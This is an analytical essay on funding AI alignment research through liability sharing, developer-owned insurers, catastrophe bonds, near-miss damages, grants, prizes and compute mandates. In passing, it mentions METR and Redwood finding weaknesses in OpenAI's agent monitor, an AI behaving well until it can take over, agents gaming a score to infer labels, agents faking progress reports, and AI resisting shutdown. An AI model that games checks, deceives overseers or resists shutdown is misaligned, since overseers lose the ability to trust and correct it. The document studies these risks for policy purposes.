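Access to employees is worth less if they are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who knows about a safety problem now has a reason to hesitate before mentioning it to an assessor.

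According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators and send them home.

In October, METR published a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on the test and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. Reviews like these give outsiders information they could not get from the company alone, but a few people working for a few weeks can't vouch for everything a frontier developer does.

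There are also very few such people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a team of six from METR, METR would need 36 people. Precautions against leaks make the shortage worse. METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and negotiators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, each developer would need its own evaluators, and lessons learned at one might never reach the others.

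## Ways to pay for the missing research

The remedies address different premises of the argument that alignment research is underprovided. Liability and insurance can make a developer count more of a catastrophe's cost as its own. Grants, prizes or joint projects can cover part of the cost of research when too much of its value goes to others. Cheap research labor changes which remedies work, because funders can then easily buy AI agents' time but may not be able to buy a developer's scarce computing power or a reliable check of the results.

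### Making rivals share the damages

When an American insurance company fails, other insurers in the state pay its customers' claims through a guaranty association. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. If one of them caused a disaster and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

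Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. A new safety method would halve that chance for any developer that used it. The table ignores the small chance of two disasters.

| | Separate liability | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer at fault pays | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Each rival pays | $0 | $500 billion |
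| Damages that nobody pays | $1 trillion | $0 |
| Value to the discoverer of using the method itself | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Value to the discoverer of both rivals using it | $0 | $5 billion |

Shared liability doubles the method's value to its discoverer, and the whole increase comes from rivals' use of it, so the discoverer has a reason to share the method, as Friedman intends. But the discoverer still gets only a third of the method's $30 billion value to society. If the method cost $20 billion to develop, no developer would pay for it alone, but the three could profitably pay for it together. Under separate liability they could not, because the method would be worth only $15 billion to all three combined.

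Developers have no more reason than before to take care with their own models, because the one at fault loses $1 trillion either way. They would have less reason if rivals paid sooner. If the developer at fault owed only the first $500 billion, its θ for this disaster would fall from 50% to 25%. The simplest way to prevent this is to make rivals pay only after the developer at fault has nothing left. Friedman doubts that this is always best for AI, because a bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or give a foreign competitor the company's staff and technology. As one alternative, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer has to repay.

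If riskiness is measured by computing power or revenue, which mostly reflect a company's size, a developer that spent more on safety might owe just as much for its rivals' disasters. Rivals that share the cost also have a reason to help keep evidence of fault out of court, as other plant owners did after Three Mile Island. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

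Even the whole industry could not pay for the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The three developers in the example could together pay less than a fifth of that, and doing so would bankrupt all three.

### An insurer that the developers own

Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for specific catastrophes such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more, and a developer could not insure itself through a subsidiary. After talking with insurers, he expects hardly any to offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants the developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear plant operators did. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies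 cover them jointly, which would cost the developers more.

A mutual would also help with spillovers. In an earlier example, a safety method cost $100 million to find and was worth $50 million to each of four developers. If that value came from fewer accidents, a mutual insuring all four could charge each of them $25 million to fund the research, share the method with them all and leave each better off. Insurers have done safety research before. Trout mentions that car insurers developed crash tests long before the American government's road safety agency did.

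A $2 billion policy would cover 0.04% of a $5 trillion disaster, so the mutual's inspections and research would matter far more than its payouts. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6–10% of the sum insured for smaller policies of this kind. If a mutual charged 5%, five developers with $2 billion policies would pay it a total of $500 million a year, and a fifth of that would fund $100 million of research.

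Evidence from other industries is encouraging. According to Trout, insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it. He finds that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutual insurers. But the technology in those industries changed much more slowly than AI does.

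An insurer can also lower its costs without making anyone safer. Trout cites cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their clients. A mutual insurer might even avoid safety research. If courts hold developers liable only when they fall short of normal industry practice, a discovery that raises that standard exposes every member to more lawsuits. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the standard would not matter.

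If AI agents made research cheap, a mutual could buy a lot of it. Unlike an evaluator that earns a fee, it would also have its own money at stake when it judged whether a method worked. But the developers would own the mutual, so the public would still have reason to want an independent check.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use *catastrophe bonds* to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. An AI developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happened, the investors would lose their money, which would go toward the damages.

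The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because that guess is so uncertain, they would want an extra return of four to six times the expected loss, so the developer would pay them 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million, the bonds could cover $350–500 million of damage.

Each developer's payments would depend on an independent safety rating, to reward caution, but the reward is tiny at this scale. On $100 million of cover, a difference of four percentage points in payments is worth $4 million a year, less than Anthropic earned in half an hour at its October rate. The market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. Even if five developers each had $1 billion of cover, the same difference would be worth only $40 million a year to each.

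The price of the bonds might be more useful than the payments. If investors demanded a return of 30% a year, the public would learn that people with money at stake thought the risk was high. The signal would be imperfect, because investors might also avoid the bonds for fear that a disaster would lower the value of their technology shares at the same time.

The bonds also need a clear rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event might not coincide with real harm. Paying when industry-wide losses reach a set level avoids disputes about fault, but a developer's own care then has less effect on whether its bond pays.

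### Damages for near misses

After human extinction, nobody could collect on a bond, an insurance policy or a court judgment. In the interview with Filan, Weil replies that courts should charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, its developer would pay *punitive damages* on top of compensation for the victim's loss. These damages would reflect the risk of harm too large for anyone to insure or sue over.

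Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The first danger amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million a life, the developer has imposed an expected cost of about $81 billion on everyone else.

The damages also have to account for cases with no near miss. If such a system led to one successful lawsuit half the time, damages of $162 billion would make the developer's average payment equal to the risk. If it did so only 5% of the time, the damages would have to be $1.62 trillion, as much as Anthropic's market value in early December. If successful lawsuits were any rarer, a company of that size could not pay enough, and its θ would again be too low. The scheme therefore works best for dangers that usually cause smaller accidents first, and gives little protection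 against an AI system that behaves well until it can take over.

A developer might also respond by preventing embarrassing accidents without addressing the larger danger. Cheap research labor would make this easier, since AI agents are good at fixing faults that somebody has already specified. Weil's formula partly guards against this by setting higher damages when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Juries would have to estimate how much less likely from conflicting expert testimony. Weil thinks their errors would do little harm if they were not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the payment they expect.

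American law would have to change before a court could award punitive damages of $162 billion for an accident that did $50 million of harm. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. In this example, they would be more than 3,000 times the loss.

Remedies that raise θ keep working when agents do the research. In the earlier example of a developer dividing its agents between safety and capability work, doubling θ from 10% to 20% raised the safety share from 10% to 18%, whether the developer had a hundred agents or a million. Liability also lets the developer decide which research to do. Weil considers this its main advantage, because neither governments nor developers yet know what would make an advanced system safe.

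### Grants, prizes and joint projects

Developers can deal with some spillovers themselves by forming a research consortium, in which members share the cost and the findings. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

A consortium still ignores benefits to the public. Project D in the first example cost $10 million and was worth $2 million to each of three developers, so together they would pay at most $6 million for it. If the project was also worth $200 million to the public, a government could get it done by paying the other $4 million. But the developers would then have a reason to understate the project's value to them so that the government paid more.

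Britain's Alignment Project instead pays researchers outside the frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with partners that include other governments, foundations and AI companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60 projects for grants. The fund had reached £27 million by then. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two aims for the fund, which are to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try and to design systems that do not try.

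Much of the funded work is exploratory research that companies have little reason to pay for. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. OpenAI, one of the fund's partners, said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today.

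The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge what they have achieved. UK AISI expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. The institute does plan other academic grants. Researchers will be slower to leave secure jobs for alignment research if they can't count on another round.

Other funders have planned more explicitly for AI labor. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well the new organization hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI agents that help with theory and on chips for small and medium experiments, but not on large training runs. It argues that theory gives researchers better ways to filter what agents produce. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows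 that another British program, Safeguarded AI, funds work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Computers can check such proofs, so cheap AI labor should make grants go furthest in this field.

With a *prize*, the funder pays whoever solves a problem and pays nothing for failed attempts. If searching for a method costs $100 million and has a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be at least $200 million to attract anyone driven by profit. If agents cut the cost to $10 million, a $20 million prize would be enough, and many more teams could afford to enter. Prizes for AI safety have been far smaller. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant for a contest on the shutdown problem, the problem of building an AI system that does not resist being switched off.

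Governments can also promise to buy a technology that does not exist yet. Britain does this for other kinds of AI through a £180 million program that makes the state an early customer of small companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The companies keep the intellectual property, which suits products for the army. A similar program for AI safety should require sellers to publish their methods, because most of the benefit comes from rivals using them.

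Prizes and purchase commitments make researchers bear the risk of failure, and Arrow gave that risk as one reason for underinvestment in research. Grants are therefore better for exploratory work whose outcome nobody can describe in advance.

### A tax on AI chips

Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If sales held up, a 1% tax on $100 billion of chips would raise $1 billion, more than half of what grantmakers expect to give in 2026. The revenue would also grow as AI agents took over more research, since they run on chips.

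A flat tax would charge careful and careless developers alike. Trout criticizes the American oil-spill fund for giving companies no reason to prevent spills, since most of its money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A chip tax would at least pay for prevention, whereas the oil-spill fund compensates victims.

The tax alone would not persuade a developer to move agents from capability work to safety work, because both use the same chips. It would also make computing more expensive for the outside researchers it was meant to help. A refund for chips used on safety would solve both problems, but it would give developers an incentive to label as much of their work as possible "safety research."

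### Computing power and model access

A grant that covers only a developer's costs may not lead the developer to do much more safety research. On Anthropic's average figures, $1 million of computing brings in nearly $7 million from customers, so a $1 million grant would replace only about a seventh of the revenue Anthropic gave up by using that computing for safety research.

A government could instead require each developer to set aside a share of its computing power for safety. In the example where the developer gave 10% of its agents to safety and the right share was 53%, a 20% rule would double the research, even if nobody knew the exact right share. Someone would have to check that developers comply, because OpenAI promised 20% to its superalignment team and did not keep the promise. An auditor would need to see how the developer used its computing power, and the rule would need a definition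 of safety research that excludes ordinary product training.

A simpler option is to give outside researchers computing power directly. The Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing and credits for using AI models. This help matters more as AI agents do more of the research, because a university team with little computing power would be able to run few agents.

Credits buy access only to models that a developer is willing to offer. UK AISI has priority access to leading models for its own staff, but studying an unreleased model takes separate permission. A government could make access for approved researchers a condition of its contracts with developers. The developer would bear some risk of leaks and have to share scarce computing power, so contracts should specify how much researchers can use the models and how soon.

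### Paying for checked results

Funders have often paid researchers for their time or rewarded them for publishing, because good work was hard to measure and took effort to fake. AI agents make both arrangements easy to exploit, because they can run useless experiments for hours and write many papers with little effort.

Suppose a careful team can produce a sound finding for $100,000, and someone with an agent can produce an unsound one for $500. An outside check passes 90% of sound findings and 10% of unsound ones, as in the example about checking.

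| What the funder pays | Careful team's average profit per finding | Careless producer's average profit per finding |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 for every finding | $20,000 | $119,500 |
| $150,000 for every finding that passes the check | $35,000 | $14,500 |
| The same, but each producer forfeits a $20,000 deposit if the finding fails | $33,000 | −$3,500 |

Paying for every finding rewards careless producers most. Paying only for findings that pass the checks is better, but someone who submits 1,000 unsound findings can still expect to make $14.5 million. The deposit makes careless work unprofitable at little cost to careful teams, and the forfeited money helps pay for the checks.

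The deposit works only if producers can't run the check themselves beforehand. If they could, a careless producer would test thousands of findings in private and submit only those that passed. Wen and colleagues' agents did something similar when they worked out correct labels by watching how their score changed. A funder should therefore keep part of the check secret, as Chen and colleagues did when they held back a test from the agents.

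Some valuable research would fail any such check. For example, a team that spends a year showing that a promising approach can't work may save others a great deal of money. Resolution includes evidence of why alignment is hard among its aims. If funders paid only for successes, researchers would avoid the most uncertain questions. Funders need to support work on those questions with ordinary grants and choose the recipients carefully.

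UK AISI's *Grants* describes a compromise in which its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 a project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects the institute from a team that takes the money and does nothing, but less well from an agent that writes convincing progress reports, unless somebody examines the work behind them.

### The case against intervention

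The most basic objection is that governments may pay for the wrong research. Most of the expertise is inside AI companies, and officials have other priorities. Britain's £180 million program to buy AI from its own companies is more than six times the size of the Alignment Project, which is partly privately funded. Outside experts helped choose the Alignment Project's grants, and the variety of projects limits the damage if one theory is wrong, but this doesn't show that the grants were well chosen.

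The standard for such a fund is low, though. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the benefit to Americans alone would justify spending £27 million (about $34 million) if the money lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 19 million. A fund could therefore waste most of its money and still be worthwhile, which is a reason to accept many failures in a small program, but not to expand it a hundredfold before anyone knows whether the grants achieve anything.

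Another objection is that public money may replace private money, which economists call *crowding out*. The foundation had this problem when it bought research the developer would otherwise have paid for, because the developer could then spend the savings on capabilities. The Challenge Fund asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition, but it is hard to verify because every applicant will claim to meet it.

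OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project and said that it would continue its own safety work, but outsiders can't see whether its internal budget is smaller than it would have been otherwise. Public funding should crowd out private spending least in exploratory research that developers were not going to fund, and most in fixing faults that annoy their customers. Public research could also encourage private research, because a developer needs its own safety team to make use of published findings.

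Private remedies can also crowd out public ones. Trout takes seriously the worry that if an insurer inspected developers well, governments might never develop that expertise themselves. He replies that private regulation sometimes supports public regulation, and that an industry can regulate itself more effectively under a constant threat of government intervention.

Finally, strict rules may drive developers to countries with weaker ones. No good evidence shows how likely this is for frontier AI. The nuclear industry accepted compulsory insurance, but it could not move its power plants abroad the way an AI developer can move its training. Moving would not always help a developer, though. Weil expects negligence law to be broadly similar across English-speaking countries. A country can also apply its rules to every developer that sells there, wherever the training takes place, so a developer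 would have to give up its customers in that country to avoid them.

The risk that developers will relocate also depends on the remedy. A university grant or a prize they are free to ignore gives them no reason to move abroad, but they have much more reason to avoid a heavy chip tax or damages of $162 billion. Some rules could halt development without driving anyone abroad. Trout warns that this would happen if the law required insurance that nobody offered, so he wants governments to ensure that a mutual or a joint insurer exists.
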